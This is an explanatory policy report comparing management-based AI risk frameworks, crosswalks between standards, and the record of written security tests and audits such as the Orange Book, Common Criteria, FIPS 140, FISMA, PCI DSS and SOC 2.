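One argument for leaving out the test is that a vague requirement keeps responsibility with the company, which cannot say that it did everything the test required. If a government in 2023 had required every model to refuse 99% of a list of 500 dangerous questions, developers would have spent money on passing, customers would have trusted the models that passed, and a developer whose model later caused harm could have pointed to its score. The test would have been irrelevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which a broad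 duty to find and control severe risks would have covered.

This is a convincing argument against a single permanent test for everyone, but a less convincing defence of a framework with no tests at all, because a company can have both a broad duty and specific tests under it. HACCP is management-based regulation, yet it requires each plant to write down a limit and a way of checking it, and the regulator also inspects. Under a similar US system for chemical accidents, environmental officials can visit a site unannounced to check whether the company has followed its own plan.

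Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies are unlikely to carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless a regulator can ensure that they take the public's interests seriously when they plan. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce good results, but probably not reliably enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection. Governments have better alternatives for regulating pollution because it is easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. For frontier AI, a management-based approach may be the best available and still not be very reliable.

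### What better measurement would change

If researchers had a test that accurately predicted how often determined attackers would get past a model's safeguards, the lack of a valid measure would no longer be a reason to leave out a threshold for those safeguards. But someone would still have to decide whether a given success rate, such as 1 attack in 1,000, was low enough to release the model. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that there is no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own.

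| Reason for leaving the test out | Does it apply to a developer's own framework? | What would better measurement do? |
|---|---|---|
| One text must fit many organisations | No | Leave it in place, but make the blanks easier to fill in |
| Standards bodies separate requirements from assessment | No | Leave it in place |
| No validated measure exists | Yes | Remove most of it, except the choice of an acceptable level |
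| Thresholds age, invite gaming or help attackers | Yes | Reduce gaming, but not ageing or the need for some secrecy |
| Participants remove what they would fail | Only through bargaining inside the company | Possibly strengthen it |
| Precise promises increase legal risk | Yes, where the law enforces them | Possibly strengthen it |

Better measurement could make the last two problems worse. A company might accept a pass mark of 95% in a draft standard if it doesn't know how its monitor would perform, but it has a clear reason to object if it has measured 80%. A reliable test would also make it easier for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken a numerical promise, so its lawyers would be even more reluctant to let it make one. A law requiring every developer to publish a number would remove the advantage of having none, but developers could still choose a number they were sure to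 meet.

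## Mapping one framework onto another

A company that sells recruitment software might follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because American customers ask for it, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and fall under the EU AI Act. All three call for risk assessment and record-keeping. The company would like to test its model for bias once and file the same report under all three. To do so, it can use a crosswalk, a table that shows which requirements in one framework correspond to which in another.

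A good crosswalk saves work. A bad one can lead the company to claim credit for something its test never checked.

### NIST's method for comparing requirements

NIST runs a public programme for looking up and comparing crosswalks, and it has published a method for making them. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) tells mappers to begin by writing down who will use the crosswalk and why, what kinds of item it compares, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a way of describing the relationships, tries it on a sample, asks other experts to review the sample, and records a reason for each match.

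The simplest tables show only that two items are related. For example, a row might link a standard's control on identity governance to NIST's control on account management. The row doesn't show whether the two controls are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one has to come first. Scarfone and colleagues warn that users of such tables still have to read both documents.

A more informative style borrows five relationships from set theory. It treats each requirement as a collection of things to do (the examples are invented):

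| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example of A | Example of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both have the same content | Test the monitor monthly | Test the monitor every month |
| Subset | B contains everything in A and more | Test the monitor | Test the monitor and publish the results |
| Superset | A contains everything in B and more | Test the monitor and publish the results | Test the monitor |
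| Intersects | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Test the monitor and publish the results | Test the monitor and train its reviewers |
| No relationship | They do not overlap | Test the monitor | Lock the server room |

In the second row, a company can reuse its evidence in only one direction. Proof that it tested the monitor and published the results also covers a requirement to test the monitor, but a test report alone does not show that the company published the results.

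Mappers also record whether they compared the wording of the two items, their meaning, or what happens when someone carries them out. This choice can change the relationship they find. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have an item on issuing and checking credentials. The items are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". They only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

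### Why matches do not chain

Consider three invented controls:

> A. Test the misuse monitor every month. It must catch at least 95% of planted examples.
>
> B. Test the misuse monitor, and train the staff who review its flags.
>
> C. Train the staff who review the monitor's flags, and offer them counselling.

A intersects B because both require a test of the monitor, and B intersects C because both require training, but A and C have nothing in common. A company that followed the matches from A to B to C could wrongly file its test results for A as evidence that it offers the counselling required by C.

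If A intersects B and B intersects C, A and C could have any relationship, from no overlap to being identical, so the mapper has to compare them directly. Equal and subset matches can be chained, as long as the mapper compares the items on the same basis throughout. For example, if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C.

Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about another style of mapping, which records whether one item helps achieve another. They tell users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

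Treating A and B as equivalent also overlooks the threshold in A. Suppose the company trains its reviewers, tests its monitor and catches 70 of 100 planted examples. It would satisfy B but fail A, because 70 is below A's threshold. An assessor who accepted evidence for B as evidence for A would pass a monitor that missed 30 examples.

### What four different limits cost

Two requirements can share a title, and even the same NIST control, and still have different thresholds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found many examples in the rules that four agencies set for states that handle their data. GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020) covers the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the tax agency (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA). These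 are some of their limits:

| Requirement | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins before a lockout | 3 within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | 3 to 5 |
| How long to keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 |
| How often to assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No frequency given |

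A state system that locks an account after five wrong passwords complies with the FBI's limit but not the IRS's. A crosswalk that matched the two rules by title would not show this difference.

Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of requirements had a value that differed from at least one other agency's. GAO looked only at NIST controls with blanks for the organisation to fill in, so the share among all controls would probably be lower.

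A state could satisfy every limit in the table by adopting the strictest value for each, although GAO calls the values conflicting. It would lock accounts after three failed logins within two hours, keep records for ten years and assess its controls yearly. This is simpler than following four sets of rules, but the state would do more than some of the agencies require.

Of the 46 state security chiefs who answered GAO's question about the effects of these differences, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and other costs. None of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the other three, and some states received requests for the same documents from several agencies. The agencies spent about $45 million on these assessments over three years. GAO did not separate out the duplicated work, so that figure is an upper limit on what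 the agencies could have saved. GAO reported that eight of its 12 recommendations had taken effect by June 2024.

Private companies may have a similar problem. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counts 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies, 80 of which require companies to report incidents, plans or audits. In financial services alone, 15 cover incident reporting. GAO calls the duplication "potential" because it compared the regulations' texts and did not count how often companies file the same report twice. According to HSToday's *GAO*, industry representatives told GAO that small differences between similar controls cause confusion. Some also said that compliance leaves them less time to respond to attacks.

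The White House made harmonisation a priority in its March 2026 cyber strategy, but in July GAO was still waiting for an implementation plan and described progress as limited. These figures all come from cybersecurity. AI frameworks are more often voluntary, so a company can avoid some of the burden by adopting fewer of them.

### One hub for 13 frameworks

Comparing each of thirteen frameworks with every other would take 78 crosswalks (13 × 12 ÷ 2), while matching each one to a central list would take 13. Adding a fourteenth framework would require 13 more crosswalks with the first method and one more with the second.

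Saxton's *AI Adoption Controls Framework* is one such hub. It lists 93 controls for organisations that adopt AI and matches 13 published standards to them, so that "one assessment speaks to several of them". In *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), the table for NIST's framework, Saxton marks 47 of the 72 subcategories as met directly by a control and the other 25 as met in part.

Saxton gives every control five levels, and a "direct" match means that a company meets the NIST item by reaching Level 3. At that level, the company has documented the practice, given it an owner and applied it throughout the organisation. Measuring and reporting on the practice come at Level 4, so a direct match doesn't require them. The assessment covers an organisation and is "not a test of one AI system", so a Level 3 score doesn't show how well any particular model performs.

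The partial matches are arguably more useful, because Saxton often explains what is missing. Under Govern 1.2, NIST asks organisations to build the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, into their policies. Saxton notes that none of the 93 controls requires a company to write those characteristics into its policies as a set, so a company that relied on the hub would know what to add.

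A hub saves work when people chain matches through it, but chaining brings back the problem with A, B and C. Saxton links Govern 1.2 in part to GOV-01, a control on the company's AI policy. In the table for the ISO standard, Saxton (2026, *ISO/IEC 42001*) links the same control directly to a clause on defining the scope of AI governance. A company that followed both links might file a statement of what its governance covers as evidence that it had built fairness into its policies. Saxton doesn't claim that the statement would show this, but a user who looked only at the control numbers could conclude that it does.

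Saxton drafted both tables with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed them the next day. The tables cover 137 items, and Saxton reported high confidence in the judgements on 116 of them and medium confidence in the rest. An independent reviewer is now checking a sample of the most important matches.

### Whether two mappers would agree

The obvious way to check a crosswalk is to have two experts make it separately and compare the results. Many mapping projects have not done this. One person made and reviewed all the mappings in *AppSec Core* (2026), which matches software security practices to published standards, and the project's next priority is an independent review. Its mappings agreed with outside references well above chance, but the project has had to correct earlier figures that showed 97% to 100% agreement for links based on similarity.

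Other mappers discuss their differences until they agree, as in *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations* (2025), which matches an EU cybersecurity law to a catalogue of defences. Discussion may improve the mapping, but the final version doesn't show how often two people working alone would have chosen the same matches.

The closest available figure comes from medical regulation. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people separately labelled 101 pairs of rules from different jurisdictions as agreeing, diverging, or having one rule not covering the matter. They gave the same label to 90% of the pairs. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. A check with a language model on 36 pairs gave a kappa of only 0.54, so crosswalks drafted with AI call for caution, although other models may do better.

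Making a crosswalk is probably harder than labelling pairs that someone has already chosen. NIST's 72 subcategories and the 65 ISO items in Saxton's table form 4,680 possible pairs, and two mappers could disagree about which are worth recording. But neither of the people who labelled the medical rules had a formal qualification in regulatory affairs, and they worked from different instructions, so trained mappers who followed one method might agree more often.

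People also disagree about evidence. Huang and colleagues had raters score security controls in AI projects on a four-point scale. The raters gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. They repeatedly had trouble scoring projects that documented a vulnerability scan but did not make it a condition of release. Someone mapping one framework onto another has the same problem when one requires a policy and the other requires proof that the company enforces it.

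Some mapping errors arise because the person doing the mapping couldn't read the original standard. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes a crosswalk to 17 frameworks and warns that its control numbers for one ISO standard are unverified, because the standard is behind a paywall and only summaries were available.

### What merging frameworks can save

Some researchers want to merge the separate lists into one. In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) combined 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework into 12 controls for AI in transport. For each pair of obligations, they asked whether both required the same action on the same thing, whether one document would satisfy an assessor asking about either, and whether meeting one always meant meeting the other. Where one obligation was stricter, they kept that one.

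The AI Act has detailed requirements for the data used to build high-risk systems, while ISO's data management requirements are more general. Butt and colleagues concluded that anyone who meets the Act's requirements also meets ISO's. A transport company could therefore save work by writing one data quality report and using it for both.

Overall, they estimated that a company could replace 37 documents with 20, a reduction of 46%. Across their four invented transport systems, the reduction ranged from 25% to 50%. These figures depend on their list of the documents a company would otherwise have to write, and no transport operator supplied data. They also counted documents rather than hours, and a merged report may take longer to write than any of those it replaces. Still, writing three reports on the same data quality tests is clearly wasteful, so merging them would probably save some work.

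The accuracy of the merged set is less certain. Butt and colleagues used software to check that every obligation linked to one of the 12 controls and back, and found no broken links. But their catalogue cites 12 numbered areas of ISO/IEC 42001's Annex A, which has only nine, so some references must be wrong. The software could not detect this because it checked the links only within its own database, not against the standard. The team plans to measure agreement between independent mappers.

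Even a correct merger doesn't make the original frameworks interchangeable. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, supports a single library of controls and evidence but warns against treating an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act applies to individual systems. A bank could hold the certificate and still use a credit-scoring model that doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

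Galdon Clavell and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they match their taxonomy of AI risks to 18 frameworks. They decline to equate discrimination with an ISO control that requires an impact assessment, because discrimination is a harm and an assessment is an activity. Yet they call the leaking of personal data an exact match for AIUC-1's control A006, which also requires an activity, setting up safeguards.

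A company can also match its controls perfectly to another framework's and then fail to carry them out. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) raises this point about the Unified Control Framework, a set of 42 controls from the AI governance company Credo AI. That set does not cover independent checks on whether anyone enforces the controls.

Merging frameworks also cannot supply a threshold that none of them contains. Butt and colleagues' merged accuracy control calls for an organisation to validate its system against "defined metrics" but sets no values for them. Somebody still has to choose those values, but with a merged set of controls they would only have to do so once.

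## Security evaluations that wrote the test down, from 1983 to today

The US government began publishing security criteria for commercial computer products in 1983 and had evaluators check products against them. It later did the same for encryption products and, more loosely, for its own agencies' systems. All three efforts have run long enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of written tests.

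### The Orange Book's graded classes

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without security clearances also used. Expert advisers had concluded that no computer of the time could keep those people out of the files. After a decade of research, the Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983. Most people called it the Orange Book after its cover.

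Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, writes partly from experience, since he reviewed the Orange Book before it was published. The Orange Book sorted products into classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (the most demanding). A C2 system had to control which users could open which files and record what they did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label files by secrecy and stop secret information from reaching people without clearance, even if the file's owner wanted to share it.

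Government employees and staff from federally funded research centres did the evaluations for a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). A pass meant the product met the requirements of its class. Vendors could choose which class to aim for but could not change its requirements to suit their products.

Vendors and evaluators disagreed about what those requirements meant. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs, and they disagreed about whether a channel that two programs use to exchange messages counted as one. The authors had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but other people did the evaluations. A 1982 draft gave examples of real systems for each class, which might have helped, but the authors removed them before publication.

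Vendors and evaluators argued over such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents for C2 products, although the Orange Book required very little documentation at that level. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the vendors' engineers.

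Clearer wording would not have prevented every surprise. The 1982 draft named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, as a candidate for C2. In 1984 RACF received only a C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. Lipner thinks IBM should have expected this, since the requirement was in the book. IBM's engineers thought meeting it would slow the system down too much, but a competing product met it and received a C2.

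Evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, according to Lipner's figures, and no more than six in any year before 1994. Some of these covered new versions of products that had already passed. The highest classes attracted few products because few customers wanted systems rated that high. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Orange Book's approach to secrecy labels on military email, the system was almost unusable.

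The government then lowered its ambitions. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, and most large vendors obtained the rating. Features that C2 required, such as access controls on files, are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. He concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good because it led researchers and vendors to work for years on features that customers never used.

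### The Common Criteria let vendors choose the claims

European countries had meanwhile set up their own evaluations, so a vendor that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two. In the late 1990s, governments replaced both systems with an international standard, the Common Criteria.

It gave vendors a much larger role. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes the American scheme at the time. The vendor wrote a document called a security target, which listed the product's security functions and described its intended environment. The vendor then chose and paid an accredited commercial laboratory to check the product against that document. A government body reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate, which meant that the product had met the vendor's claims.

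Certificates also carried an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. The level measures how much analysis and testing the evaluators did, not how secure the product is. If a padlock maker claimed only that its lock resists rust, and an inspector examined that claim thoroughly, the lock would deserve a high assurance level even if it were easy to pick.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a similar case, a version of Windows that held a level 4 certificate. The evaluation had assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which is unrealistic for a computer connected to the internet.

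If a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, but it still had to fix flaws in the features that remained. Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the American scheme had never measured whether evaluations worked. The laboratories had data on the flaws they found, but their confidentiality agreements with vendors made the data hard to collect.

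Evaluations were also slow and expensive. Vendors took about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing started. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions. More recently, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reported that the average evaluation cost US$250,000 and took six months to a year. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the scheme, told GCN (2007) that evaluation was no worse than any other kind of inspection, but "it is not cost-effective".

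Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates to a public database of vulnerabilities to test whether products with higher assurance levels, which require deeper scrutiny, have fewer flaws. They found almost no relationship between a product's level and its number of known vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02). Vulnerabilities in products with higher levels were less severe on average (−0.28), but the evaluations may not be the reason, because vendors seek different levels for different kinds of product.

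The researchers had to leave smart cards out of this analysis because card makers rarely report flaws to the database. Yet one of the worst failures, ROCA, affected smart cards. This flaw, disclosed in 2017, lets an attacker work out the secret keys that certain Infineon chips generated. Evaluators had certified such chips at high assurance levels, and Estonia had put them in its national identity cards.

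### Fixed profiles and prescribed tests

By 2005, some of the countries in the Common Criteria had begun to doubt that it worked. According to Lipner, they eventually decided that examining a product's design in detail brought no benefit, and instead specified narrow features and the tests for them. In 2014, the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

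The American scheme now uses a model called exact conformance, in which every product in a category, such as firewalls, must meet the same published profile, with no requirements added or left out. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator, explains how the prescribed tests work. Suppose a vendor claims that its device supports 12 cipher suites, which are combinations of methods for encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time, and the device accepts only 9. The vendor's claim is false, and another laboratory running the same test should get the same result.

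This is a big improvement on arguing about named objects, but Patel describes several things that a pass can hide:

- Evaluators test each requirement separately, so they can miss faults that appear only when two features interact.
- They usually test a device more thoroughly when it receives connections than when it starts them, because the first is easier to set up.
- Some safety features work only when a part fails, and the evaluator may need a specially modified version of the product to make that happen.

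A certificate records none of these differences. Patel worked at one laboratory from 2019 to 2021 and can't say how common each problem is, but the explanations are convincing because they follow from how the tests work.

No profile can prescribe how to find a flaw that nobody has thought of. Evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, then try attacks that someone with limited time and ordinary equipment might attempt. They can still miss simple ones. Researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

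### FIPS 140 and tests with one right answer

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme. Independent laboratories test each module against written requirements, and government reviewers check the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) counts more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began.

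Before a laboratory can test a whole module, the vendor must show that its algorithms work correctly. One such algorithm, SHA-256, turns any message into a string of 64 characters. For the message "abc", the string begins with ba7816bf. A module that produces anything else fails, so no one has to judge whether its answer was reasonable.

Such a test is possible because the algorithm's definition gives exactly one correct output for every input. A tester can calculate the answers beforehand, and they are the same for a bank, a hospital and an army. The pass mark has to be 100%, because even one wrong answer in 1,000 means the module contains a mistake. Misuse of an AI model has no such definition, so somebody has to decide which conversations count as misuse and how many of them a monitor may miss.

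Even in cryptography, evaluators can't check some properties against a known correct answer. Modules need random numbers to make keys, and evaluators can't calculate them in advance. Instead, they estimate how unpredictable the source is from a very large sample of its output. Patel recalls that small devices often could not store a sample that large, so evaluators wrote scripts to move it off the device in pieces.

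An exact test also cannot show that the algorithm is secure. A module could pass every test by correctly implementing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved and later withdrew over fears that it contained a backdoor. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists it among several weaknesses that validated modules have contained.

The parts around the module can fail too. Hurst (2026) found in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* that several validated devices used versions of U-Boot, a program that checks a device's software before starting it. Researchers at the security company Binarly, which Hurst advises, had just discovered flaws in how U-Boot reads software files. The flaws were in the ordinary code that prepares data for the cryptography, outside the part of the device that the certificates covered.

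### The queue and the patch problem

The programme was slow despite its exact tests. NIST admitted to a "significant backlog" on its website in 2022, and in February 2024 it began giving provisional validations to modules that had waited for months. By then, only 19 modules had passed under FIPS 140-3, the newest version of the standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In a presentation for a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme.

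The queue has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 has 182 modules, but only 12 of those it names were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of the 12 had waited less than a month. Reviewers and laboratories were working on most of the others. NIST is also trying to automate parts of the process.

Validation can still take a long time. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Hurst (2026) notes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL's validation arrived about 19 months later. By December 2026, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm. An organisation that must use validated products could therefore have a deadline for adopting the new algorithms and nothing suitable to buy. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support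 from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can cost $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months.

A validation covers only the exact version of a module that the laboratory tested. Suppose a hospital uses a validated module and the vendor discovers a flaw that could expose patients' records. The vendor writes a patch within a week, but the validation doesn't cover the patched version. Until the vendor gets the validation updated, the hospital must either run an unvalidated module or leave the flaw unpatched.

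Products with Common Criteria certificates have the same problem. Vendors can apply to extend a certificate to a slightly changed product, but Patel observes that this process is much slower than attackers are. Janovsky and colleagues found one vendor that used such an update, three years after certification, to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

A certificate can also expire even if the product hasn't changed. On 21 September 2026, the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones.

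### FISMA and the paperwork problem

Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) in 2002. It covers the security of agencies' own systems and, in GAO's summary, requires each agency to "develop, document, and implement" a security programme. This is mainly a process requirement. NIST writes the standards, and agencies assess their systems themselves or hire contractors. A system passes when a senior official approves it to operate and accepts the remaining risk.

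NIST published the first version of its control catalogue, SP 800-53, in February 2005 but did not finish SP 800-53A, the companion with procedures for testing those controls, until July 2008. For more than three years, agencies had to show that they were using the controls without a finished set of test procedures.

Agencies had to report how many of their systems had completed a formal review and approval, which they usually repeated every three years. Critics complained that agencies were producing documents instead of security. The State Department told Congress that it had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of these documents, or about $1,400 a page. A system could change many times before anyone updated its documents.

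The department instead scanned its computers frequently for missing patches, weak passwords and similar faults, and gave each office a score and a grade. Between July 2008 and July 2009, its measured risk fell by about 90%, but the score counted weaknesses rather than break-ins, and offices had an obvious reason to fix the faults that affected their grades. GAO later found that the scores covered only Windows computers, so an office could get a good grade while its routers had serious flaws.

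Other agencies followed. NIST issued guidance on continuous monitoring in September 2011, and Congress updated FISMA in December 2014. But frequent scanning did not replace formal approval, and some agencies struggled with both. In November 2014, auditors at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of its 47 major systems were running without valid approval. The next year, the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

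The auditors were right that the agency managed its security badly. But completing the 11 approvals might not have kept the intruders out, because an official can approve a system that has serious weaknesses.

### What precision cost

| Programme | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Defense Department | Government evaluators | The product meets the requirements of its class |
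| Common Criteria, early model | The vendor, sometimes using a published profile | A laboratory the vendor pays | The product meets the vendor's claims |
| Common Criteria, US model today | The US scheme, in a profile for each kind of product | A laboratory the vendor pays | The product passed the profile's tests |
| FIPS 140 | NIST | An accredited laboratory | One version of the module meets the standard |
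| FISMA | NIST, with blanks that agencies fill in | The agency or its contractors | An official accepts the remaining risk |

The tests became more precise as they covered less. The Orange Book's evaluators tried to judge a whole operating system and spent years arguing about the wording. Today's Common Criteria evaluators can get a clear answer about 12 cipher suites, but they no longer try to judge whether the whole operating system is secure. FIPS 140 has the most exact tests, and they cover only calculations. An AI framework could probably include a precise test for a filter or an emergency stop much sooner than one for a claim that a model is safe.

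Certification can be slow even when a test is precise. A computer can check thousands of SHA-256 outputs in seconds, but people still have to test the rest of the module, write the report and review it. If an AI developer released a new model every three months and each validation took as long as OpenSSL's, the developer would release six more models before the first certificate arrived. Automated checks like the State Department's can keep up with that pace, but they find only the faults that someone has already programmed the scanner to detect.

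## Compliance audits and whether passing them reduces breaches

Most of these government schemes evaluated products. A company that takes card payments or stores other firms' data has to show that its own organisation is secure, often through a compliance audit. Two of the best-known are the SOC 2 audit and the audit under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Both are old enough that researchers have tested some of the assessors, and insurers have data on which companies later lose money. Certificates for AI are too new to have a comparable record.

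### A test beside each requirement

PCI DSS began in 2004 as a programme led by Visa. Two years later, Visa and four other card companies set up a council to maintain it. The standard has 12 broad requirements, divided into hundreds of controls. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) counted 851 in version 3.2. The council prints a testing procedure beside each requirement.

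For example, a shop must not keep the data from a card's magnetic stripe once the bank has approved a payment. To test this, the assessor chooses a sample of the shop's computers and searches their files for such data. If the assessor finds any, the shop fails. The council names the evidence, the test and the threshold, which is more than NIST does for least privilege. Stevens and colleagues still object to the sampling because it might miss the one computer with a problem, while software could search every computer for card data, which follows a known format.

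Most shops never have an on-site audit. The card companies generally require one only from merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year, and sometimes from those with more than 1 million (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020). Other merchants fill in a questionnaire and pass a security scan every three months. A scanning company probes the shop's website over the internet and must fail it for any flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The merchant cannot change this limit, just as an applicant cannot change HITRUST's pass mark.

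The questionnaire is much weaker. Its most comprehensive version has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. For the rest, the bank relies on the shop's honesty and competence. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card company may fine the shop if a breach follows.

### SOC 2 and the report it replaced

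In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm tests controls that the company wrote itself. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes general criteria, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the company describes its system and the controls it uses to meet those criteria.

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked over a period. That period is usually six to 12 months, according to 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing.

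Suppose a payroll company's control is "We remove departing employees' access within 24 hours." For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the procedure and confirms that the company has set it up. For a Type 2 report on the whole year, the auditor picks 25 people who left and compares their last day with the day their access ended. If two of them kept their access for a week, the auditor lists both as exceptions and decides whether they are serious enough to affect the overall opinion. The AICPA does not set a number of exceptions at which a company fails. The company could have avoided both exceptions by promising to remove access within ten days.

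SOC 2 exists partly because companies misused an earlier kind of report. The AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70, in 1992 for a narrow purpose. If a manufacturer paid an outside company to run its payroll, the manufacturer's auditors needed to know whether the payroll figures were reliable. One SAS 70 report on the payroll company could serve the auditors of all its customers.

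SAS 70 had no list of security requirements, so the company under audit chose its own control objectives. A data centre could choose objectives about door locks and billing, leave out protection against hackers, and still receive a favourable report. Data centres and software companies advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. In 2011, the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with SOC 1, for controls that affect financial statements, and introduced SOC 2 for security and related subjects.

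SOC 2 added the missing subject matter, but a customer who asks only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report learns as little as one who sees only an AIUC-1 certificate.

### Six scanners and a shop full of holes

Rahaman and colleagues tested the payment-card scanners by building an online shop and planting 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and 26 of those were serious enough that the shop should have been denied a certificate until it fixed them. The researchers obtained scans from six companies, four of them approved by the council. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws they had to fix to pass, then requested another.

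All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner left 7 of the 29 flaws, the worst approved scanner left 18, and one unapproved scanner left 25. None of the six companies noticed that the shop let customers send their login details unencrypted, or found the planted weaknesses to SQL injection, an attack that involves typing database commands into a form such as a login page.

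Some of these flaws are hard to find from outside. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, and only one found either of the two SQL injection weaknesses. But some payment-card scanners also let through a flaw they had found. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix. One reason may be that a strict scanning company could lose customers to a lenient one.

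The best scanner also falsely reported a SQL injection weakness in the shop's currency menu, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

In May 2019, the researchers also ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 1,031 of them (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had tampered with them, which the researchers rated as medium severity. More alarming flaws were less common, with 14% of sites failing to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 5% exposing a database port. These results suggest that certification did not reliably show that a site met the standard, but they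 don't establish that a thief could easily rob most of these shops.

The council already makes scanning companies pass a test on a deliberately flawed website before it approves them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing the test so that scanners can't learn the answers. Even so, when the researchers bought scans as ordinary customers, the four approved scanners certified a shop they should have failed. A researcher could test an AI certifier the same way, by submitting an agent with 30 known faults and counting how many had to be fixed before the certifier passed it.

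### Following a flawed standard perfectly

Stevens and colleagues asked what could go wrong at a company that did everything in a standard and nothing more. Six researchers examined PCI DSS, the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, and a security standard for the electricity grid. They found 148 problems, including 46 in PCI DSS.

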